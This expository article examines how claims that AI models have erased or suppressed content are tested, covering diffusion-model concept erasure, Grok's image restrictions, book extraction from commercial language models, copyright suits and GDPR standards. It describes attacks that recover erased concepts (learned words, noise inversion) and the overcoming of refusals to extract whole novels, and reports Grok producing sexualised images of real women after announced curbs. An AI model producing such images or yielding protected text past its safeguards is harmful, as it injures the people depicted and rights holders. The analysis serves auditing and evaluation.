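The usual test is to prompt the model for the erased concept by name and count the pictures in which a classifier detects it. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026), for example, generated 200 pictures of each erased object from one prompt. For nudity, many papers use a public list of 4,703 prompts, each with a fixed seed, and the NudeNet detector.

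A fixed seed gives only one image per prompt. In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) ran 200 prompts with the benchmark's seed and then with 20 random ones. For the prompts that had passed with the benchmark's seed, they also measured how often new seeds produced nudity.

| Model | Failures, one set seed | Failures, 20 seeds | Failures on new seeds, prompts that had passed |
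|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.5% | 85.2% | 70% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 76.0% | 81.1% | 55% |
| UCE | 35.5% | 33.5% | 25% |
| ESD | 14.0% | 12.8% | 7% |
| ACE | 14.0% | 12.3% | 4% |
| SalUn | 2.0% | 2.2% | 1% |

Koma and colleagues call this "probabilistic forgetting" and warn of a "safety illusion". The illusion concerns individual prompts. As with language models, one seed per prompt gives a fair estimate of the average failure rate, which hardly changes with more draws. But one clean picture is weak evidence that a prompt is safe. Even the original model produced a clean picture for 31 of the 200 prompts, and 70% of the new pictures for those prompts contained nudity.

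The last column gives a share of pictures, so it doesn't show how many prompts are unsafe. If every prompt that ESD had passed had the same 7% failure rate, about 77% of them would fail at least once in 20 attempts. If a few prompts caused most of the failures, far fewer prompts would fail at least once.

The researchers' remedy focuses training on starting noise that still produces the concept. In 4,000 pictures, it cut ESD's failures from 510 to 201 and those of a method called ACE from 491 to 60. The researchers used one nudity detector for training and another for scoring, and had people check 2,000 pictures per method, so the gain is unlikely to come from fooling a detector. They acknowledge that very rare starting noise may still produce the concept.

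### Other prompts and learned words

An erasure method trained on a concept's name may not stop the model from producing the concept in response to other inputs. In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) tested seven methods by teaching each model a new word for the erased concept. They kept the model's weights fixed and adjusted only the numbers that represent the word to fit a few example pictures of the concept.

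Averaged over ten objects and the seven methods, a classifier recognised the erased object in 9.9% of pictures when the prompt used its ordinary name and in 57.9% when it used the learned word. The rate for the original model was 77.9%. For two film stars, using the learned word raised the rate from 8.2% to 67.1%. In the few cases where no learned word worked, the models could also produce poor pictures of unrelated subjects.

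The example pictures might have taught the model something new. The learned word consists of 768 numbers, which can hold far more than the 1,500 bits of the text string that Feng and colleagues examined. Pham and colleagues therefore tested the technique on concepts that a model had never learned. They trained one small model on all ten handwritten digits and another without zeros, and the learned word for "zero" worked worse on the second. On Stable Diffusion, the technique worked much worse for film characters who were rare or absent in a large public data set of training images than for those who appeared there often.

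These are the right controls because they stand in for a retrained model. However, the researchers show the results as sample images rather than success rates, so there is no baseline to subtract from the 57.9%.

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of test on seven erasure methods and 13 concepts. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept. In the completion test, the original model ran the first 10 of 50 steps and the model with the concept erased finished the picture.

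| Method | Plain prompt | Learned word | Adversarial prompt | Completion | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 26.8% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 21.0% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 7.2% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 16.6% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 10.3% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
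| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

UCE, RECE and ESD-x change only the layers that connect the text to the image. STEREO searches for adversarial prompts and trains the model against them. The task vector method trains a copy of the model on the concept, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model.

Lu and colleagues distinguish between methods that steer the model away from a concept and methods that destroy its ability to produce the concept. Resistance to the learned word is weak evidence of removal on its own. The three methods that resisted it best also did the most damage to unrelated concepts (last column), so some of their apparent forgetting may be general loss of ability.

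A weakness of the completion test is that the original model may already have sketched the object after ten steps, so the erased model only has to fill in the details. In another test, the erased model filled a blank square in the middle of a picture of the concept. Every method scored above 60%, but the square covered only 19% of the picture and the classifier judged the whole picture, so the score is little evidence of what the model added.

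How often an erased concept reappears also depends on the sampler, the rule for removing noise at each step. With the usual deterministic sampler, ESD-x produced the erased concept in 3.6% of pictures. With a standard sampler that adds some fresh noise at every step, the rate was 20.6%. Adding extra noise and keeping the best of 24 pictures raised it to 30.7%. If the first two figures come from the same number of attempts per prompt, a developer who tests one sampler learns little about how often the concept will appear with another.

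### Choosing the starting noise

A tester who has the model's weights can also work backwards from a picture to starting noise that reproduces it. Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) did this for nine erasure methods and six concepts in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*. In every case, they found noise from which the erased model rebuilt good-quality pictures of the concept. For each picture in a sample, they found at least ten very different noise vectors that reproduced it.

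This result may be due more to the technique than to the model's memory. The noise contains as many numbers as the compressed picture, so it can encode the whole picture, and a flexible generator may be able to produce almost any picture from some noise. Recovering a picture is evidence of memory only if the noise that produces it is likely to be drawn at random, or is easier to find than the noise for a concept the model never learned.

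Rusanovsky and colleagues address this by measuring how likely the noise is. For a noise vector z of d numbers, the negative log-likelihood is

NLL = (d/2) · ln(2π) + ‖z‖² / 2

where ‖z‖ is the length of the vector. With d = 16,384, random noise gives about 23,250, with a standard deviation of about 90. They compared the values for pictures of the erased concept with those for ordinary photographs:

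relative distance = (distance of erased-concept values from random noise) / (distance of ordinary values from random noise)

A ratio near 1 means that the noise required to generate the erased pictures is no more unusual than the noise required for other pictures. The highest ratio was 2.49, for parachutes erased with ESD, and many erased models had about the same ratio as the original model.

As a further check, they cut a picture of a church into small tiles and shuffled them. The noise for the intact picture had a value of 23,050, about two standard deviations from the average. The noise for the shuffled picture had a value of 23,890, about seven standard deviations from the average, and the model rebuilt that picture poorly. The technique therefore does not work equally well on all images.

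The likelihood of a noise vector depends only on its length. A vector of only +1s and −1s has exactly the average length, so it would count as typical even if the plus signs traced the outline of a church, though random sampling would never produce it. The measure can detect some unnatural noise, but it does not give the chance that a random seed yields the concept. A shuffled picture is also a lenient control, because it resembles nothing the model learned to draw. An unfamiliar building would be a stricter control, since the model could assemble it from familiar parts. The best comparison would be a model trained without churches, which the study lacks.

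Random seeds carry no information about the concept, so when ESD produces nudity in 12.8% of pictures from random noise, the result can't be attributed to the tester. *Unlearning at the Starting Line* (2026) instead searches for noise that brings a concept back, which can reveal rarer failures but lets the search supply some of the information.

*TINA* (2026) uses an empty prompt both to find the noise and to generate the picture, so any defence tied to words is irrelevant. *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the improved version, *TINA+* (2026), with six attacks that use prompts or learned words. After STEREO had erased Taylor Swift from the model, all six failed, while TINA+ succeeded in 94% of cases, compared with 100% on the original model. For Van Gogh's style, TINA+ succeeded in 46% of cases against STEREO and 76% on the original model.

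Xiang and colleagues also propose a method that trains the model to turn noisy pictures of the concept into versions without it, both with and without a prompt. TINA+ recovered Van Gogh's style in none of 50 cases against this method, although the model's general picture quality stayed close to the original model's. This result partly answers the objection by showing that a capable generator need not reproduce whatever picture a tester works back from.

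This is weaker evidence that the style is gone. When the researchers trained only the predictions made with a prompt, TINA+ still succeeded 66% of the time. Training only those made without a prompt reduced this to 2%. The defence works by training on the route the attack uses, so an attack that uses another route may still succeed. Fifty clean cases leave a 95% upper bound of 5.8% on the failure rate. Later fine-tuning could also restore the style, and *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) criticises existing work for paying little attention to whether erasure survives it.

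### What the detector counts

All these percentages depend on a program that detects the concept in pictures. For nudity, this is often NudeNet, which reports body parts. *ScaleErasure* (2026) gives NudeNet's counts by body part for several methods. Of 1,042 detections in the original model's pictures, 680 were armpits or bellies. UCE reduced total detections by 38%, to 646, but detections of female breasts, buttocks, genitals and anuses rose from 303 to 345.

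Thresholds also differ between papers. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) counted NudeNet scores above 0.45, while *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) used 0.8 because lower thresholds gave many false alarms. For artists, the first paper counted a style as present if it was among the classifier's top ten guesses, while Xiang and colleagues counted it only if it was the top guess. With 129 styles, random guessing would put Van Gogh in the top ten 7.8% of the time and first 0.8% of the time.

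Two detectors can disagree widely about the same images. In *TEA* (2026), NudeNet flagged 67.9% of one set from FLUX.1-dev, a newer model, while a detector based on a vision-language model flagged 11.5%. Part of the gap may come from different standards for what counts as nudity. Detectors also make errors. A manual check in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) found both missed and false detections.

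False alarms limit how low a leak rate an image test can measure. Suppose a detector catches 90% of real leaks but also wrongly flags 10 of 500 harmless pictures, or 2%, in a trial. If it then flags 80 of 4,000 pictures generated by an erased model, also 2%, false alarms alone could account for all 80, so the best estimate of the model's leak rate is zero.

The upper bound is less reassuring. At 95% confidence, the true rate of flags could be as high as 2.4%, and the false alarm rate could be as low as 1.1%. The leak rate could then be

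(0.024 − 0.011) / (0.90 − 0.011) ≈ 1.5%

With a perfect detector and 4,000 clean pictures, the bound would be 0.075%, twenty times lower. Generating more pictures hardly helps, since even with an unlimited number, the bound would stay at about 1% because the tester still wouldn't know the false alarm rate exactly. Looking at the 80 flagged pictures helps much more. If all of them are harmless, the tester can exclude them as false alarms, and the bound falls to 0.075% / 0.90, or about 0.08%.

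Checking the pictures by eye matters even more after an attack, because a search for pictures that the detector flags will also find ones it flags by mistake. Three of the attacks on Xiang and colleagues' model appeared to recover Taylor Swift in 4% to 8% of cases. The researchers looked at the eight pictures behind those figures, and none resembled her.

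## Tests of deployed products, court evidence and regulators' standards

Someone who wants to know whether a chatbot still gives out their address can usually test only the product, without access to the model's weights, its token probabilities or a retrained model. Journalists and publishers are often in the same position, and regulators may be too. Their results describe the whole system on the day of the test, not just the model.

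### What surrounds the model

Suppose a model copies a protected passage in 2% of its answers to a certain prompt, and an output filter blocks 99.9% of those copies. Users who send that prompt receive the passage about 20 times per million attempts. A tester who sends it 10,000 times has an 82% chance of never seeing the passage, and can't tell whether the product has a filter or the model itself rarely produces the passage. The difference matters if the company also sells access to the model without the filter, because those customers would get the passage a thousand times as often. An instruction in the system prompt can also hide information, and the company can change that instruction at any time.

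Web search can cause the opposite mistake, because a copied paragraph may come from a page that the product fetched seconds earlier. Such a copy is not evidence that the model remembers anything, and no unlearning method would prevent it. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, OpenAI says that ChatGPT turns the user's question into a search query, sends it to Microsoft's Bing, picks the links that look relevant and requests those pages. To test what the model remembers, a tester has to switch search off or use text that is not on the open web.

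The distinction may also matter legally. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) describes a brief that the Wikimedia Foundation asked to file in October 2026. The foundation considers training the models behind ChatGPT likely to be fair use, the exception in US copyright law that allows some copying without permission. It considers fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers unlikely to be fair use.

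A chat window usually offers no control over temperature, top-p or the seed, so the tester doesn't know which distribution the answers come from. A programming interface (API) may offer some of these settings, but it may bypass filters that protect ordinary users. Repeated answers may not be independent if the product remembers earlier conversations or the company sends different users to different versions.

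Updates limit how long a clean result stays relevant. Suppose a tester collects 1,000 clean answers to one prompt in a week, and the company replaces the model after the first 900. Only 100 answers come from the new version, so the 95% upper bound on its leak probability is 3%. If the company doesn't announce the change, the tester will treat all 1,000 answers as coming from one model and wrongly report 0.3%. A leak remains useful evidence after an update, because it still shows that the product produced the information on the date of the test.

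### Grok after X announced restrictions

In January 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women in photographs. On 14 January, Musk's social network X announced "technological measures" to stop the Grok account from editing images of real people in revealing clothing (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*).

This is a claim of suppression. Removing information from the model would help little, because the user's photograph supplies the person's appearance and the model needs information about bodies and clothes to produce many harmless pictures.

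The announcement referred to the Grok account, which answers requests publicly on X, but people can also use Grok as a private chatbot or through its image tool, Grok Imagine. According to LBC, Guardian reporters uploaded pictures of fully clothed women to Grok Imagine after the announcement and asked it to show them in bikinis. The tool made short videos of the women undressing.

Malwarebytes, a security company, gives the figures for a larger test in which nine Reuters reporters prompted Grok after the announcement. In the first round, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts (82%). In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had said that the person was vulnerable or would be humiliated. Five days later, it produced them for 29 of 43 prompts (67%), even when reporters said that the person had not consented.

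Fifty-five prompts are enough to refute a claim that the chatbot no longer makes such images, but too few to show that it improved between the rounds. If nothing had changed, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in ten. That calculation treats the prompts as independent, although they came from only nine people. The prompts in the two rounds may also have differed.

X's statement may still have been accurate for the public account. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that the account no longer produced the same flood of such pictures, but gives no count. The same request could therefore succeed or fail depending on where the user sent it, and testing only the public account would have made the restrictions look more effective than they were.

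AI Forensics, a European non-profit, examined pictures that users had made with Grok. Euronews (2026) reports that an overwhelming majority of this content from mid-January depicted nudity or sexual activity. Users' pictures show what people use a product for, which a tester's own prompts can't. But they don't show how often the restrictions fail, because refused requests produce no pictures to collect.

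xAI did not explain which requests it meant to block. According to The Independent, it repeatedly answered Reuters with the sentence "Legacy Media Lies". The reporters therefore had to decide for themselves what counted as a failure.

### Books recovered from commercial language models

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues measured how much of a book's text they could recover from four commercial models through their APIs (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They ran the experiments between mid-August and mid-September 2025. The only part of the book they gave the models was a short opening passage.

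Their score is the share of a book's words that the output reproduces almost verbatim and in the right order:

near-verbatim recall = words in matching passages / words in the book

They joined matching stretches separated by only a few differing words, then discarded passages with fewer than 100 matching words. This rule excludes stock phrases and chance matches but also misses shorter copies. The table shows the results for the first Harry Potter novel.

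| Model | Attempts needed to overcome refusal | Further queries | Cost of further queries | Share of book recovered | Longest passage (words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 480 | $119.97 | 95.8% | 6,658 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 171 | $2.44 | 76.8% | 9,070 |
| Grok 3 | None | 52 | $8.16 | 70.3% | 6,337 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 31 | $1.37 | 4.0% | 821 |

Spending $120 to extract a novel makes little sense as piracy, because a paperback costs less, but the result is very strong evidence of what the model holds. A model that had never seen the text would have practically no chance of writing thousands of its words in order. Ahmed and colleagues also tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models had been trained, and none of them got past the first stage of the test.

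The 4.0% figure for GPT-4.1 reflects where the model began refusing to continue, after the end of the first chapter, and it may have memorized much more of the book. The researchers used different settings for each of the four models and warn against ranking them by risk.

Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, was already known to have memorised, and they mainly report the most successful run for each, so their results don't estimate how many books these models can reproduce. Even so, most of the experiments recovered 10% of the book or less, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced more than 94% of four books, two of them still under copyright in the United States. The most successful run is the right test of a claim that determined users can't obtain protected text, and these results refute that claim for the versions tested.

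Ahmed and colleagues told the four companies about the results on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. By 29 November, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat interface. On 9 December, the procedure still worked on some of the systems. The results are not evidence about the models that have since replaced the ones tested.

### Twenty million conversations as evidence

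To measure how often ordinary users receive protected text, a tester needs records of real conversations, because an attacker's success rate doesn't show this. Normally only the company has such records, but The New York Times obtained some through its lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, filed in December 2023. Other publishers brought similar cases, and a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed.

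Both sides had experts search these logs and also tested the models directly. The table gives the results according to OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a brief arguing its side of the case.

| Evidence | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Logs searched by OpenAI's expert | 20 million conversations | 24 verbatim copies |
| OpenAI's expert, prompts about randomly chosen works | 710 works, over 68,000 outputs | No copies |
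| OpenAI's expert, adversarial prompts | 19 works, over 9,400 prompts | 2.3% of the text on average |
| Experts for the Times, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis, adversarial tests | Over 250 million prompts | Partial copies of under 2.6% of works, with under 4.4% of each on average |

The 24 copies amount to 1.2 per million conversations. The publishers' experts, who looked for different sets of articles, found between 0.02 and 1.1 per million. If the sample is representative, these figures support a claim that ordinary use rarely produces verbatim copies. At OpenAI's rate, a service would still produce about 1,200 copies in a day with a billion conversations.

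The rate is low partly because few people ask a chatbot for old news articles. In an earlier filing, OpenAI (2025) said the publishers conceded that more than 99.99% of the 20 million conversations did not relate to their claims about outputs. That leaves fewer than 2,000 relevant conversations. If all 24 copies are among them, the rate is at least 1.2%, ten thousand times the rate for the whole sample. This is a rough estimate because the concession predates the publishers' access to the sample, but it shows how much the rate depends on which conversations the tester counts.

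Test results also depend on what counts as a copy. The longest verbatim passages reported in the brief were 29 and 43 words, and Ahmed and colleagues' 100-word minimum would have excluded both. The publishers also complain about close paraphrases, which a search for exact wording misses.

The publishers dispute that the sample is representative. In a motion of July 2026, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the lawsuit began and compressed tens of billions more, which made them unsearchable. They say OpenAI replaced over a million conversations in the sample because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. The first version of the sample that OpenAI delivered had about 19 billion redactions, or some 950 per conversation. A judge called that version unusable, and OpenAI supplied one with fewer redactions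 in January 2026.

The publishers asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample. OpenAI responded in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026).

Missing conversations matter if they differ from the rest. People who use a chatbot to get around a paywall might be more likely to delete the conversation. If 10% of all conversations are missing and copying is ten times as common in them as in the rest, the true rate of copying is almost twice the rate in the remaining logs. No analysis of those logs can rule this out.

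The date of a log also matters, because logs from before a product filtered its output are closer to what the model itself produced than later logs, which show what the filter let through. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the court ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter against copied text. PPC Land reports that the two sides' opening expert reports identified 68 alleged copies in 108 million conversations, which equals the 20 million and the 88 million combined. That is 0.6 per million, so the older logs do not seem to contain many more copies, although the experts may have used different matching rules.

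### How many attempts count in New York Times v. OpenAI

The Times's complaint included an exhibit of examples in which ChatGPT reproduced its articles. In its February 2024 motion to dismiss, OpenAI said these examples took tens of thousands of attempts to produce. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, OpenAI still accuses the newspaper of manipulating prompts to manufacture "forced regurgitation". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT’s Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the court in March 2026 to make the publishers hand over the prompts and outputs behind the exhibit.

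The total number of attempts is not very informative without the number per article. Suppose 20,000 attempts produced copies of 100 articles. If the tester made one attempt for each of 20,000 articles, a single request produces a copy for about one article in 200. If the tester made 200 attempts for each of only 100 articles, the model reproduced every article, and a persistent user could probably obtain any of them.

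The same applies to the publishers' 250 million prompts, which OpenAI presents as a sign of how extreme the testing was. But the publishers claim about 10.8 million works, so if the experts had divided the prompts evenly, each work would have received only about 23, fewer than the 128 answers per question that Reisizadeh and colleagues allowed for.

OpenAI's own finding of no copies also doesn't rule out copying from many works, because the 68,000 outputs concern only 710 randomly chosen ones. With no copies from any of them, the 95% upper bound on the share of works that would yield copies is 0.42%, or about 45,000 of the 10.8 million. The adversarial test covered only 19 works, and its average of 2.3% could mean a few phrases from each, or 44% of one article and nothing from the rest.

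OpenAI argues that no ordinary user would think of such techniques. This is a fair objection to using the tests to show what readers receive from ChatGPT in place of a newspaper, but it doesn't bear on whether the model contains the articles. The publishers' experts worked with non-public models and with settings that the chat product doesn't offer, so their tests are better evidence about the model than about the product.

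United States courts have not settled how much weight to give repeated attempts. In April 2025 the judge allowed claims of direct and contributory copyright infringement to proceed despite OpenAI's objection, according to Loeb & Loeb's *New York Times v. Microsoft Corp* (2025). OpenAI now compares the experts' low recovery rates with the Google Books case. According to PPC Land, the plaintiffs' experts in that case extracted 16% of the text, and an appeals court still found fair use.

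On 4 September 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and the publishers asked for summary judgment, a decision without a trial. OpenAI again relied on the 24 copies in its 23 October answer to the publishers' motion, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). The judge had not ruled by 2 November. The publishers have not asked for a ruling on OpenAI's outputs, because they want the court to decide first whether OpenAI may use the sample.

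In June 2025, two other American courts ruled in cases against Anthropic and Meta that training on books can be fair use. Ahmed and colleagues note that both judgments mention the lack of compelling evidence that the models could reproduce the plaintiffs' works. Such a finding is based on the evidence one side presented, which may not show everything the model can do. Researchers have since extracted whole books by other authors from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B.

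### Lyrics from simple prompts in GEMA v. OpenAI

GEMA, the society that collects royalties for German songwriters, sued two OpenAI companies in a German court over lyrics by nine authors. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA argued that OpenAI's chatbot reproduced large parts of the lyrics verbatim in response to simple questions. On 11 November 2025 the court essentially upheld GEMA's claims for an injunction, information and damages.

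The simplicity of the prompts affected who was responsible. Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit* summarises the court's reasoning that OpenAI, not the user, is responsible for the outputs because it chose the training data, designed and trained the models, and so largely determined what they produced. The court also considered whether the original elements of the lyrics remained recognisable, so a few wrong words did not stop an output from counting as a copy. We cannot tell from this reasoning what the court would have decided if GEMA had needed thousands of attempts or had put half of each lyric in the prompt.

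The Munich Regional Court held that a model's memorisation of the lyrics is itself a reproduction under copyright law, separate from the reproduction in an answer (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*). It accepted that the European exception for text and data mining covers copies made to prepare training data, but not the memorisation that results from training.

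On this view, suppressing the lyrics with an output filter is not enough, and the order reflects this. According to a case summary, *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the order bars OpenAI from reproducing the lyrics and from storing them on infrastructure in Germany.

If OpenAI changed a model to comply and it stopped reproducing the lyrics in response to the same simple questions, it could still contain them. The appeal is pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich, which may reject the view that memorisation counts as a copy.

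### What European data protection law asks for

Article 17 of the GDPR requires an organisation to erase someone's personal data without undue delay in certain circumstances, such as when the person withdraws consent and no other legal ground applies. A company can show that it has deleted the record from its training files, but the law doesn't provide a test for whether a trained model's weights still retain the data, or specify what evidence would be enough to show that they don't.

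The closest thing to a standard is Opinion 28/2024 from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities (EDPB, 2024). The opinion sets two conditions for considering a model trained on personal data anonymous, and therefore outside the GDPR. The likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training data directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not. Both assessments must take into account "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or anyone else.

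The developer bears the burden of proof. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explains that the developer's evidence must cover attacks that try to reconstruct training data. National authorities then assess each model case by case.

To test the opinion's wording, one has to turn it into a statement about probabilities, such as:

Pr[method a, with effort e, yields personal data about person i] ≤ τ

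for every person i in the training data and every combination of a and e that someone is reasonably likely to use. The threshold τ stands for "insignificant". A second version of the statement replaces the method with an ordinary user's query. A developer who relies on sampling would have to show that the upper confidence bound is below τ.

The opinion gives no value for τ, and it isn't obvious whether the threshold should apply to each query, each person or each year of operation. At one leak per million queries, a service that answers ten million queries a day leaks personal data ten times a day. Someone could reasonably consider that rate insignificant per query but unacceptable per day.

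The number of attempts allowed matters just as much. If a prompt reveals an address with a probability of one in 100,000, then 100 attempts have a 0.1% chance of revealing it at least once, and 100,000 attempts have a 63% chance. The same model would pass a 1% threshold in the first case and fail it in the second. The GDPR's explanatory recitals list cost, time and available technology as factors in deciding which means are reasonably likely to be used to identify a person. By that standard, thousands of automated attempts are not an extreme effort. Ahmed and colleagues used a program to send their 5,179 attempts, and they describe this stage as cheap. Their results concern famous novels, which appear in training data far more often than most people's addresses, so they do not show that personal data would be as easy to recover.

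It is also unsettled which people and prompts to test. If the training data cover a million people and a tester extracts nothing about 1,000 chosen at random, then at 95% confidence up to 3,000 of the million could still be exposed to the same attack. Those 3,000 may well be people with unusual records, as in Wei and colleagues' experiment with rare area codes. The prompts could contain only a name, or also an employer and a home town that an acquaintance would know. A correct guess can harm the person as much as recalled data, so the tester must then decide whether it counts as a leak.

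The opinion's wording rules out some weak tests. It covers direct extraction, "including probabilistic" extraction, so a developer would struggle to defend a test that uses only greedy decoding. It also covers means available to anyone, so a developer who publishes the weights can't rely on a filter in its own product.

According to a second IAPP article, the assessment should document the likelihood of extraction along with other criteria. This record would be most useful if it stated the prompts, budgets, judge and threshold, so that an authority could disagree with a particular choice and repeat the test. Anonymity is a much broader claim than erasure, because a developer that has met one person's request by suppressing their address may still have a model that holds data about everyone else.

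### What access auditors have had

No independent audit confirmed a deletion or suppression claim in any of these cases. The tests that reached clear conclusions found leaks. The Reuters reporters used Grok as any customer could. Ahmed and colleagues used APIs, where they could choose some settings but could not see token probabilities.

The publishers' experts in the New York Times case had by far the most access, including training data, conversation logs and non-public models. They needed a lawsuit to get that access, and they were looking for copying rather than verifying that information was gone.

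OpenAI controlled the conditions under which the News Plaintiffs inspected its training data. They describe a "sandbox", a single room in San Francisco where they had to search the data on laptops OpenAI provided. They report nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week and say OpenAI refused to install some of the software they had supplied in advance. They also say that in November 2024 OpenAI's engineers erased their programs and search results from one of the machines. OpenAI replies that the Times had asked for the change that caused this, that no actual data was lost, and that the newspaper only had to run its searches again.

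The publishers then spent another three months negotiating searches that OpenAI would run. Having the company run the searches saves an auditor time, but it makes the result depend on the company under investigation. The publishers also allege that OpenAI had already searched its own data for their articles, and that it had a set of 78 million conversations without identifying details while telling the court that such searches were impractical. OpenAI denies obstructing them.

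Some claims can't be checked without this kind of access. In its October 2026 filing, OpenAI says it used a blocklist to keep the publishers' websites out of data it took from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. If a model trained on the filtered data still reproduced an article, the blocklist might have failed, or the model might have learned the text from another site that had copied it. An auditor would need to search the training data to find out which, and would need some assurance that OpenAI actually used that data.

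## Proofs and records in place of output tests

An auditor who doesn't want to rely on a company's word can ask for evidence of how the company produced its model, such as a mathematical guarantee for the unlearning method, a training log that someone else can rerun, or a cryptographic proof that the company ran a particular computation. All of these concern the claim that the model is as if it had never been trained on the data.

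### What certified unlearning guarantees

Let U be the model that an unlearning method produces, and R the model that comes from a reference procedure with no access to the forget set, such as retraining. Both are random. The method is (ε, δ)-certified if, for every set M of possible models,

Pr[U is in M] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R is in M] + δ

and the same holds with U and R exchanged. The inequality comes from differential privacy, a theory of how much a published result can reveal about one person's data. Exact unlearning is the case where ε and δ are both zero, as *The Unseen Threat* (2026) notes.

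Suppose M is the set of models that give Anna Weber's address in response to a certain question under greedy decoding, and 1% of retrained models are in M. The table shows what the guarantee allows when δ is zero. The last column is e^ε / (1 + e^ε), the highest accuracy any test can reach in telling unlearned models from retrained ones when half the models are unlearned and half are retrained.

| ε | Factor e^ε | Highest chance that the unlearned model gives the address | Highest accuracy of any test |
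|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.1% | 52.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 1.6% | 62.2% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 2.7% | 73.1% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% | 99.3% |

When ε is 5, the inequality with the two models exchanged limits how likely the unlearned model is to give the address. Since 99% of retrained models withhold the address, the unlearned model must withhold it with a probability of at least 0.99/148, or about 0.7%.

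A small δ allows rare failures. For example, a method that properly retrains the model 99% of the time and returns the original model the other 1% would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.01.

The limits in the last column apply even to relearning, probes and attacks that nobody has invented yet, and no experiment can provide that coverage. But the guarantee does not ensure that the model stays useful. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) allows any reference procedure that has no access to the forget set, so a method that replaces every model with random weights would count as perfect unlearning. The paper's guarantee also applies only to particular training examples and does not cover removing a concept.

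### Why large language models lack such guarantees

Most proofs assume a convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl, as in logistic regression, a simple classification method. Deleting one record moves the bottom of the bowl by at most a small, known amount, and a little random noise hides any remaining difference. The loss of a neural network has many low points, and a small change in the data can lead training to a different one. According to Koloskova and colleagues, earlier proofs for non-convex losses required smoothness, and some also required a single best solution, which practically no neural network has.

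One method that works for any loss is to scale the weights down so that, taken together as a vector, their length is at most C, and then add noise to each weight with variance

σ² = 8C² · ln(1.25/δ) / ε²

With ε at 0.5 and δ at 0.00001, the noise added to each weight has a standard deviation of about 19C. In a model with a billion weights, the noise vector would be about 600,000 times as long as the weight vector, and the model would be useless.

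Koloskova and colleagues spread the noise over many steps of fine-tuning on the retain set. They also limit the size of each update or of the weights, so the method needs no assumptions about the loss. Under their basic formula for limited updates, the total noise is greater than if it were added all at once, but the training between steps can repair some of the damage the noise does.

*Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) points out that if an unlearning method's guarantee holds for every possible starting model, the method cannot reliably produce a good model faster than the fastest retraining. The guarantee must also cover a starting model with random weights, and the results from the random and trained models must be hard to tell apart. A method that reliably turned a trained model into a good unlearned one would therefore have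 to do nearly as well from random weights, which would make it a way of training from scratch. Guarantees that use information about how the original model was trained may avoid this limit.

Certified methods also typically need more than the forget set, such as retain data or control over the original training. According to *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025), most practical methods for large language models are not in this group. When a provider keeps receiving deletion requests, someone could combine clues from several versions of the model, so *Minimax Gaussian Mechanisms for Continual Machine Unlearning* (2026) applies the guarantee to the whole sequence of released models.

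### Checking a guarantee by experiment

Even a correct proof may not apply to the model in question. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, trained small models many times. Each time they added a random half of some candidate data, made the model unlearn it, and used membership inference to guess which half they had added. A small ε would keep the guesses close to chance, so frequent correct guesses give a lower bound on ε.

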